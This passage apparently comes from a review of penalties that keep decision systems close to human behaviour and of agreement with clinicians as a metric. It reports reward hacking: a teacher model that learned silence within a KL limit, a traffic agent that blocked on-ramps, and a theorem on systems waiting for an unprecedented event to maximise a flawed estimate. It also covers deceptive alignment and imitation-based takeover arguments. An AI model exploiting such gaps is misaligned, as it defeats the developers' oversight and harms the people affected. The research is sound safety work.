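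TD3 without the copying term did badly on most of the records. Moderate changes to the weight between copying and optimisation made little difference, but larger changes in either direction reduced performance on some tasks. Performance also varied a lot between attempts by the same trained policy, as it did for the other offline methods. A policy with a good average could still make some very bad attempts, which would matter much more in a hospital than in a simulator.

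*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern, although its penalty kept the drones close to their own earlier policy rather than a human one. The drones won almost no games without a penalty and more than half with a penalty weight of 0.0001, but their performance collapsed at a weight of 0.01.

### Mixing doctors' prescriptions with survival

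The medical evidence points the same way but is much weaker. Wang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation*, used records of 22,865 intensive care admissions to train a system that recommends drugs each day. It maximises a weighted sum:

(1 − ε) · (expected return) − ε · (difference from the doctors' prescriptions)

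The return is based on a reward of 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. Dividing the objective by 1 − ε gives the usual form, with a penalty weight of λ = ε/(1 − ε). The best results came with ε at 0.5 and 0.6, which correspond to λ values of 1 and 1.5.

The table compares the mixed system with others that recommended from the same 1,000 drugs. Overlap is the number of drugs on both the system's list and the doctor's, divided by the number on either list.

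| System | Estimated mortality | Overlap with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Copies prescriptions only | 22.1% | 0.38 |
| Optimises survival only | 21.2% | 0.06 |
| Optimises survival, with a copying term added | 20.1% | 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues' full system | 15.7% | 0.41 |

The second and third rows are the fairest test of the copying term because the systems are otherwise similar. Adding the term more than doubled the overlap with doctors and lowered estimated mortality by about one percentage point. The full system also had a different design, so its larger advantage may have other causes.

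No patient received treatment from any of these systems. Wang and colleagues estimated mortality from the values that each system assigned to its own policy, and Rhee's stroke study found that such values can be far too high. Wang and colleagues also report that patients died least often when their doctors' prescriptions were closest to the system's, but Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern with policies that chose doses at random or never treated anyone. Wang's study shows that a mixed objective can make recommendations look more like a doctor's, but it provides little evidence that patients would live longer.

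Yan (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, criticises penalties that compare only actions, because a series of doses that each differ slightly from the doctor's could gradually bring a patient into a condition the records hardly cover. Yan's method therefore also limits the conditions a treatment plan may lead to. It reduced estimated mortality by 78% compared with the doctors' decisions, but an estimate that large is a reason to check the estimation method before believing it.

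### When is it better to follow orders?

A system could treat a human decision as evidence of what the person wants, instead of being penalized for departing from it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences.

In each round, the person orders one of several actions and the robot decides whether to obey. The person knows how much she cares about each feature of an action, such as its speed or cost, but the robot does not. Her orders follow the Boltzmann model of random mistakes. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature, then picks the action that scores best by that estimate.

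If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the person ever makes mistakes. Any single order may be a mistake, so the robot uses a long series of orders to learn what she usually wants. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they copied in a similar way. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

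A robot can do better by obeying when its model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still learned to do better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is better for a designer to include too many features than too few.

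They also describe a way to detect a missing feature. Suppose a system models a doctor as caring only about a treatment's speed and cost. Treatment A is the slowest and most expensive, C is the fastest and cheapest, and B is between them on both. No combination of weights on speed and cost makes B her single best choice, so if she orders B, that suggests the model is missing a feature. She may have ordered it because the patient is allergic to C, which the system doesn't take into account.

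A robot that picks the preferences under which a person's orders so far are most likely should almost always obey the first order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey for ten rounds and check whether it would have obeyed each order if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when its model of the person's preferences was missing features, and equally well when no features were missing.

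They also suggest making the robot obey with a probability that starts high and falls over time. This is much like starting with a large λ and reducing it as the system learns what the person wants.

The check works only for orders that the robot's model cannot explain. If the clinic's doctors always underestimated the risk for one group of patients, a system could explain their decisions perfectly by inferring that they cared less about that group. It would pass the check and act on this wrongly inferred preference instead of simply obeying.

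## When does such a penalty fail to prevent harm?

A deviation penalty can itself cause harm when the system cannot do what people do. Paul Christiano gives an example in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital from his blog on AI control. He imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, whereas it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

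The robot matches the person most closely if it always fails, because the person fails 5% of the time but never stacks the blocks slowly. The KL divergence of the always-failing robot from the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, but the divergence is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also lower for always failing (0.59) than for always stacking slowly (0.69).

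Rewarding the robot for stacking does not help if the penalty is a KL divergence, because no finite reward outweighs an infinite penalty. A fixed penalty of λ for each mismatch works better. The always-failing robot also differs from the person 95% of the time, so stacking slowly adds only 0.05λ to the average penalty. If the reward for a finished stack is 1, the robot will stack at any λ below 20.

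Decision support software can have the same difficulty. Suppose doctors feel each patient's abdomen and refer 5% of patients. Software that sees only the written record could order a scan for everyone, but the doctors never do this because they can examine patients by hand. A KL penalty therefore rules out the scans. The software could match the doctors' referral rate by referring a random 5% of patients, but it would miss about 95% of those the doctors would have referred.

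Christiano sees no easy and principled way to fix direct imitation. He thinks the most obvious response is to maximise something even when the goal is to imitate. A developer could infer what the person is trying to achieve and have the robot pursue that. Or a rater could score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, and the robot could learn to score highly. A sensible rater would prefer a stack built slowly to one that collapsed. But a robot that maximises scores may find actions that the rater wrongly scores highly, so Christiano still thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation.

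### One action in a million

A single large error in the utility estimate can also make a KL penalty fail. Suppose people take some disastrous action once in a million cases, and the system wrongly values it at 10 units and everything else at 0. At λ = 0.5, the system multiplies the human probability of that action by exp(U/λ), or about 485 million, which gives it about 485 times the weight of all the alternatives together.

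| λ | How often the system takes the disastrous action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |

The penalty is too small because it depends on the logarithm of the human probability. If people take the action once in a million cases, the penalty for always taking it is λ · log(1,000,000). At λ = 0.5 this is 6.9 units, less than the expected gain of 10. If people took the action once in a billion cases, the penalty would rise only to 10.4.

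A developer who tested the system at λ = 2 would probably never see the disastrous action. Lowering λ to 0.5 would make the system take it almost every time.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How much damage such errors can do depends partly on how common the very large ones are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat estimated utility as true utility plus an error and ask when a KL penalty keeps the error under control. The answer depends on whether the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows:

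e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

If the estimated utilities of people's decisions are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average estimated utility while its KL divergence from the human policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

Such a policy does what people do in nearly every case and chooses decisions with enormous estimates in the rest. For example, it can raise its average estimate by at least 10 units by choosing decisions with estimates above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of cases. The table compares the KL divergence for a heavy-tailed distribution, where the estimates for people's decisions exceed x with probability 1/x³, and a light-tailed one, where the probability is e^(−x).

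| Estimates the policy seeks out | Share of cases | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the value estimates have a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain in estimated value with a smaller and smaller penalty by choosing actions with larger estimates. If the enormous estimates are all errors, the policy is no better than the human policy, however high its estimated value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

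The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to increase both the estimated utility and the divergence. They are more worried about cases where developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then true utility rises without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero.

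Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. If a system's estimates are exact for very good and very bad treatments but noisy for mediocre ones, its errors could average zero at every level, and the highest estimates would still nearly all belong to mediocre treatments.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to see which kind of tail occurs in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a language model gave the best example they found as 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of about 13.

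This is good news about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. Other researchers have found that optimising a reward model too far makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that are not independent of quality. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the estimates, but a cap of 10 would not have stopped the one-in-a-million action.

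### Limiting how much more likely an action can become

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that does not depend on the size of the error. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Her alternative is a quantilizer. It ranks the actions people might take by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of human behaviour, and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 0.1, it picks from the tenth of human behaviour that looks best, and with q = 1 it copies people.

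A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the human policy does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the human policy's, however wrong the utility estimate is. With q = 0.1, it would take the one-in-a-million action at most once in 100,000 cases, even if the utility estimate for that action were a billion units.

This bound is useful for rare disasters but not for common mistakes. The referral clinic's doctors make errors in 6% of cases, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make them in up to 60%. The bound also weakens when a system makes several decisions in a row. If it quantilizes each of six decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence could become a million times as likely. Ranking whole treatment plans would be safer for a course of treatment.

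Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee as a bound on true utility:

E[true utility] ≥ E[U] − k/q

Both averages are for the quantilizer, and k is the average harm from people's decisions that the estimate U leaves out. If developers know only k, no other strategy has a better guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if U leaves out harms and not benefits. Suppose U leaves out both harms and benefits of doctors' decisions, and these cancel out on average. A quantilizer might keep the decisions with the harms and discard those with the benefits, so the doctors' average would not limit the damage.

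Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. In all three, quantilizers did better by the true measure than systems that simply maximised the flawed reward. One quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, so the clear gain over imitation came on a task the guarantee did not cover.

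### Chi-squared penalties

Developers can also keep a penalty but make it much stricter about rare actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ h) = Σ π(d)² / h(d) − 1

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between how often the system chooses an option and how often people do, while chi-squared depends on the ratio itself. If the system always takes an action that people take once in a million cases, the KL divergence is 13.8 and chi-squared is about a million.

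Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ times the square root of chi-squared. For a choice between two options, the table shows how much better the rarer option must look before the system chooses it more than half the time.

| How often people choose the option | Advantage needed with KL | Advantage needed with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2λ | 3.3λ |
| 1% | 4.6λ | 10λ |
| Once in a million | 13.8λ | 1,000λ |

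At λ = 0.5, the system would have to overvalue the disastrous action by 500 units before taking it. But a very good treatment that doctors hardly ever use would also need a 500-unit advantage before the system chose it.

The case for this penalty rests on a correlation between what the system maximises and the true goal. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulation, the true goal is to shorten total commuting time, and the system maximises average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the system learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving and left the drivers on the ramps stuck. People hardly ever do this, so their driving provided almost no evidence about how speed relates to commuting time when the ramps are blocked.

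If estimated and true utility have a correlation of r across people's decisions, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (estimated gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Each gain is the improvement over the human policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding utility under the human policy. If r is 0.9 and chi-squared is 1, an estimated gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 6, the same estimated gain does not guarantee any true gain. The bound applies only to policies whose every possible action is one that people sometimes take.

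Like Yan's method for planning medical treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty covers the situations a system reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the system's estimate put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original policy's actions but took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table shows true utility in three simulations. Values closer to zero are better.

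| Training | Diabetes | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.3 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.4 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.2 | −1.3 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 | −11.7 | −1.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| Trained on true utility | −43.4 | −2.7 | −0.9 |

Every penalty prevented the worst results. In the diabetes simulation, including situations in the penalty made a large difference, while switching from KL to chi-squared made a small one. The scores are somewhat higher than a developer should expect in practice, because the penalty weight was chosen to maximize true utility, which a developer relying on a flawed estimate can't measure.

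Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this method still gives weak protection in the worst case. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true utility that has correlation r with the estimate. The result is another chi-squared penalty, slightly adjusted and with a different weight. In standard deviations of estimated utility, Laidlaw and colleagues' weight is √(1 − r²), which never exceeds 1. Liu and colleagues divide this by r, so their weight rises from about 0.5 when r is 0.9 to about 10 when r is 0.1. This increase makes sense because a system with a nearly useless estimate should stay very close to what people do.

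Their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five simulated environments. Developers still have to choose r without seeing true utility, and the correlation provides no information about actions that people never take.

### When the human policy is only a prediction

These methods all work best if the developer knows exactly what people would do. In practice, developers usually have only a model that predicts people's decisions. A carefully built model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so a KL penalty based on it doesn't rule out actions that people never take.

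Suppose a clinic's records include 98 patients with a certain allergy, none of whom received a particular drug. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from few cases, gives a 1% chance that the next such patient will receive it. If the doctors would never prescribe it, the KL divergence of their policy from this prediction is only 0.01, so the prediction appears very accurate. But if a system overvalues the drug by 5 units, at λ = 1 it will give the drug to 60% of these patients.

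Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that more data may not solve this. Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For any hypothesis that fits the records, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts that people will maximise the system's estimated utility. The records cannot count against this second hypothesis, because both have made the same predictions so far.

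If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. A system with a KL penalty can then wait for the event and start maximising its estimate, with a total KL divergence of at most about 14 however long it continues.

More records help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the theorem implies that this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

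### The teacher who stopped talking

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a second system learned to play the teacher, starting from Mixtral's predictions. The teacher's reward depended on an automatic rating of how positive the student's replies were. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation to 10 or 20.

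The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so staying silent together reliably earned reward. Starting the silence used much of the KL limit, but continuing it used little, because Mixtral assigns high probability to continuing a repeated pattern. The teacher could sustain the silence well with a limit of 20, and some of the time with a limit of 10. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original model's to the trained teacher's about 85% to 89% of the time.

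A KL limit of 10 allows a system to always do something that the model predicts about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The trained teacher was therefore probably further from human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral suggested.

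In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones or more frequent, although the average divergence per word was lower. A developer who monitored only that average would have missed the problem.

The experiment involved only a few training runs, and the behavior it produced, a teacher staying silent, was impolite but not dangerous. Still, the experiment shows a system steering a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, which is the central step in the theoretical argument.

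Some other limits are worse than KL even when the developer knows the human policy perfectly. Cohen and colleagues show this for total variation distance, which measures how much probability the system moves from some actions to others. Under a total variation limit, the system increases the probability only of the actions it rates highest. A minimum agreement rate has the same weakness. If a system must match clinicians in 95% of cases, it can use the other 5% for whichever departures it overvalues most.

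### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator for cases where several models of the human remain plausible. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

| | Refer | Do not refer | Prescribe the drug | Ask for help |
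|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% | – |
| Model 2 | 70% | 29% | 1% | – |
| Model 3 | 65% | 35% | 0% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 29% | 0% | 11% |

In this invented example, one plausible model assigns zero probability to the doctor prescribing the drug, so the imitator never prescribes it either. As long as the true human policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the real human policy. Cohen and colleagues also cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time.

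Nobody has yet tested the ideal version of the method because it requires too much computation. A developer could approximate it with several separately trained models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility. They also acknowledge that avoiding everything people might not do could limit how far a system can outperform people. In decision support, asking for help is fairly easy because a clinician is often already there to take the case.

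### Is it safe just to copy people?

If the harm comes from maximising a flawed estimate, a developer could instead train the system only to imitate people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

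In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger raised the opposite worry. People plan, so a system that imitates their decisions well will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. For example, a person may think only a limited time ahead, while the system learns to plan like them but with no time limit. It could then have aims that no human has, and reasons to gain power to achieve them. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters, and noted that small mistakes in copying might be harmless.

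Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would count against such a planner, because even people who try very hard at something don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed. A system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from that kind. It might instead learn that people plan within human limits in most situations and without limits in a few, but Cohen and Hutter consider this a needlessly complicated account of the data.

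Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that part of a system has its own goals and imitates people during training only to avoid being changed. Such a system would need another part to predict what people do. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would tend to gradually remove the scheming part, because all it does during training is approve the other part's predictions, but they say this is "not a knockdown argument".

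Their main argument is strongest for situations similar to those in the data. Nobody has ever had the chance to control all of humanity, so the data cannot show what people would do with that power. The claim that few people would choose extinction is more convincing, but it rules out only the worst outcome. The admissions program at St George's discriminated because it closely copied the decisions of human selectors.

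Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter also co-wrote the paper with the silent teacher, and the two positions are compatible. A system that only imitates people may assign a small probability to an action no person would take, but it will rarely take that action. Adding a utility estimate gives the system an incentive to find such actions and take them far more often.

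## What happens when agreement becomes the target?

Agreement becomes a target once decisions depend on it, as when a hospital buys the system with the highest agreement rate or a developer keeps adjusting a model until the rate stops rising. Some researchers recommend using it this way. Oehring and colleagues write that it is crucial to use decision support in cancer care only where its agreement with clinicians is high.

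In the referral clinic, that advice works until agreement reaches 94%. The clinicians are right in 94% of cases, so System C, which is always right, agrees with them at that rate. Its developer can raise agreement further only by making C repeat some of the clinicians' 60 errors. Every ten errors it repeats raise agreement by one percentage point and lower accuracy by the same amount.

System D also agrees with the clinicians 94% of the time, but it disagrees only where they were right, so raising its agreement removes errors.

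| Agreement with clinicians | Errors, starting from System C | Errors, starting from System D |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0 | 120 |
| 97% | 30 | 90 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

A manager who sees only the 94% agreement rate can't tell whether the next percentage point will add ten errors or remove ten. That depends on whether agreement already exceeds the clinicians' own accuracy, which a real clinic rarely knows. Above that level, the system must be repeating some of their mistakes.

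### Choosing the highest score

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail once people optimise it. In the regressional variant, someone picks the candidate with the highest score on an imperfect measure, and part of that score probably comes from the measure's imperfection. This can happen without cheating or unusual circumstances.

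A system disagrees with the clinicians when it makes an error they avoided, or when it avoids an error they made. Both lower the agreement rate equally. Suppose two vendors offer the clinic a system:

| | First vendor | Second vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the clinicians were right | 20 | 30 |
| Clinicians' 60 errors repeated | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 93% | 96% |
| Total errors | 30 | 80 |

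The second system makes more errors of its own, but it wins on agreement because it repeats most of the clinicians' errors.

In Guerdan and colleagues' comparison of AI judges, the judge that best matched the combined human labels was clearly not the best one.

### When stricter selection does harm

Picking the best of many imperfectly measured candidates usually still beats picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when being more selective stops helping. They write the measured score M as true quality G plus an error ξ:

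M = G + ξ

Someone then keeps only the candidates with the highest M. The effect on their average quality depends largely on how common very large errors are.

| True quality | Error | Average quality as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Between fixed limits | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
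| No limit on how bad | Heaviest tail for the worst candidates | Can fall without limit |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. The first three rows assume that the error is independent of quality. In those rows, even the power law only lowers the quality of the buyer's choice to that of a random pick. In the last row the error depends on quality, and selection can do much worse than chance.

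The third row looks odd, because a higher score ought to be at least weak evidence of higher quality. The explanation lies in how far large errors overshoot. If the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^(−β), errors above some large value exceed it on average by that value divided by β − 2. The average score of candidates with quality g that pass a high threshold m is therefore:

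m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

If quality runs from 0 to 1, β = 3.5 and the threshold is 3, the best candidates need an error of at least 2 to pass, and those that pass score 4.3 on average. Worthless candidates need an error of at least 3, and those that pass score 5 on average. So among candidates above the threshold, a higher score is a sign of lower quality.

For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If score and quality have a correlation of ρ across all candidates, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than:

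α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is keeping the top 48%. With 0.99, it is the top 14%, and a buyer who wants the top 1% needs a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply everywhere. When quality and error both followed power laws and quality had the thinner tail, selection caused harm in one calculation only when it kept about one candidate in four million.

In the clinic, a system's accuracy and its agreement rate can never differ by more than six points, because the clinicians make only 60 errors. If the clinicians are good, choosing the system with the highest agreement can't lead to a disastrous number of errors. But the harm from those errors isn't limited in the same way, because one missed cancer may outweigh hundreds of unnecessary appointments. The heavy tails that can defeat a KL penalty can therefore matter for agreement too.

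The independence assumption also fits agreement badly. Repeating a clinician's error raises a system's agreement and lowers its accuracy, so the gap between agreement and accuracy is related to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If quality and error (the gap between score and quality) both follow bell curves, and quality varies more than error, stricter selection on the score keeps raising quality, however quality and error are related. They call this case benign because quality rises even though the score becomes less and less informative about quality among the top candidates.

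In their heavy-tailed example, the largest errors tended to belong to the worst candidates, and selection drove quality towards its minimum. Quality fell faster when the error's tail was lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from the earlier results. This is a single example that they constructed to be tractable, but it shows that a buyer has to know both how large the errors are and which candidates get the large ones.

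### Unusual cases and changed users

Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. The driving planner that used no cameras is a clear example, because it scored well on mostly straight roads but not on harder routes.

A clinic could make the same mistake with rare diseases. If 20 of its 1,000 patients have unusual conditions, a system can mishandle all 20 and lose at most two percentage points of agreement. A developer could more than make up for that loss by having the system copy 30 of the clinicians' errors on routine patients.

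Sometimes the system itself changes the conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has already shown. Each item is a number. The user says whether the next one should be higher or lower, and the program adjusts by a step that shrinks over time. The program's designer has to choose the step size.

The designer tests step sizes on a simulated user whose original taste counts for as much as 50 items of content. The real user is more impressionable, with an original taste that counts for only five items. Across 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, the test score and the real score had a correlation of 0.8. But the step size with the best test score earned 986 points with the real user, while the best available step size earned 56,539.

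The scoring rule exaggerates the contrast. An exact match between an item and the user's current taste is worth 100,000 points, so a few near-perfect matches can make up most of a total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. They argue more broadly that a test on fixed data cannot detect changes the program causes in its users, and a comparison with a clinic's old records is such a test.

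### When people have seen the advice

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone raises a measure in a way that does not raise the goal. The easiest way to do this with agreement is to show people the system's advice before they decide. Their decisions move towards the advice, and the agreement rate then measures how much people rely on the advice.

Suppose the referral clinic introduces System C or System D, and its clinicians adopt the system's answer in some of the 60 cases where they would have disagreed.

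| Disagreements in which clinicians adopt the advice | Agreement with either system | Clinicians' errors with System C | Clinicians' errors with System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 60 | 60 |
| Half | 97% | 30 | 90 |
| Three quarters | 98.5% | 15 | 105 |
| All | 100% | 0 | 120 |

The rise to 97% reflects 30 corrected mistakes in one clinic and 30 new ones in the other. When a developer pushed C and D towards the clinicians, both ended up with 60 errors. Here the clinicians move towards the system, so they end up as accurate as the system, whether that makes them better or worse.

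OncoDoc2, a French program for breast cancer, shows how easily readers can mistake one kind of agreement for the other. Doctors answer questions about a patient, and their answers lead through a decision tree to the treatments that a local guideline recommends. Oehring and colleagues list its agreement with tumour boards as 72.9% "without OncoDoc2" and 93.4% with it, and cite the second figure as an example of high concordance.

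The original study, *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* (2007), instead compared the decisions of the board at Tenon hospital in Paris with the guideline, before and after the board began to use OncoDoc2 routinely. According to its abstract, agreement rose from 79% to 93%. The review has a different starting figure, but either way the change was in the doctors' decisions.

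The 93% therefore shows how often doctors followed the guideline while using OncoDoc2. The lower figure is a better guide to how often the program would agree with doctors who had not seen its advice, because the program is meant to reproduce the guideline. A hospital that followed the advice to use only systems with high agreement could reject OncoDoc2 based on the lower figure but accept it based on the 93%, which resulted from doctors using the program.

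The doctors' decisions may well have improved. Before OncoDoc2, they departed from the guideline mainly because their treatment plans left out steps, and these omissions became much rarer afterwards. Software could plausibly help by reminding doctors of missing steps. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes at the hospital explain the difference, and following a guideline is a proxy for helping patients.

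*Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers' compliance* (Ricci-Cabello, Carvallo-Castañeda et al., 2023) reviewed 35 studies of ways to get doctors to follow breast cancer guidelines. None of the studies had measured what happened to patients. The review cites an earlier meta-analysis by the same group, in which patients treated according to guidelines had a death rate about a third lower. Those patients may also have been fitter to begin with, as in the Watson survival studies.

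### Following wrong advice

OncoDoc2 also provides a direct test of whether more agreement would have been better. *Physicians' Attitudes Towards the Advice of a Guideline-Based Decision Support System* examined 394 decisions by boards in three hospitals. Because doctors sometimes entered a patient's details incorrectly, the program's advice contradicted the guideline in 21.3% of decisions (about 84).

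The doctors followed the wrong advice in about 18 of those 84 cases and chose what the guideline recommended in about 55. Over all 394 decisions, they followed the program 75.4% of the time and the guideline 86.8%.

If the doctors had always followed the program, agreement would have been 100%, but they would have followed the guideline in at most 78.7% of cases. A target of full agreement would therefore have made their decisions worse by the study's own standard. More agreement would have helped in the 8.6% of decisions where the doctors failed to follow correct advice, but done harm in the 4.6% where they followed incorrect advice.

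Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the arithmetic behind such cases. A person's final decision is right if they follow correct advice or override wrong advice. In their example, a system is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions. Someone who follows all ten recommendations is right seven times, and someone who overrides them all is right three times.

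Someone who follows seven of the ten recommendations could be right between four and ten times, depending on which seven they follow. If they picked the seven at random, they would be right 58% of the time on average, which is worse than following every recommendation. You therefore can't tell from a 70% reliance rate whether a supervisor is improving the decisions or making them worse.

From their definitions it follows that:

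final accuracy − system accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

with each term as a share of all decisions. A person improves on the system only if more than half of their overrides are correct.

Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean results better than the system would have achieved without a human. A system can meet this standard while making its users less accurate. Suppose the referral clinic's clinicians accept D's answer in half of the cases where it disagrees with them. They override it in the other 30 and are right every time, so final accuracy is 91%, compared with 88% for D alone. The clinicians and D are complementary by this definition, even though the clinicians were right 94% of the time before they had D.

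Schoeffer and colleagues also warn against judging a change to a system by accuracy alone. If a system is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it more often will make their decisions more accurate, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. With a worse system, the same explanation would make their decisions less accurate.

### Reliance and influence

Even a complete and accurate record of who followed which recommendation doesn't show how much difference the advice made. When the clinicians and System C agree in 970 of 1,000 cases (97%), 940 of those decisions would have matched without the advice, so the advice changed 30.

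Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue for this reason that agreement is insufficient as a measure of a system's effect on decisions, and that counting how often people change their minds is insufficient too. By influence they mean a system's capacity to change a person's decision, or their confidence in it. To assess whether that influence is good, a researcher needs the person's first decision, the advice, the final decision and the right answer. When the first decision and the advice differ on a yes-or-no question, there are four possibilities:

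| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person wrongly ignored the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly ignored the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice caused an error |

The first and last rows both raise agreement, and both count as a change of mind.

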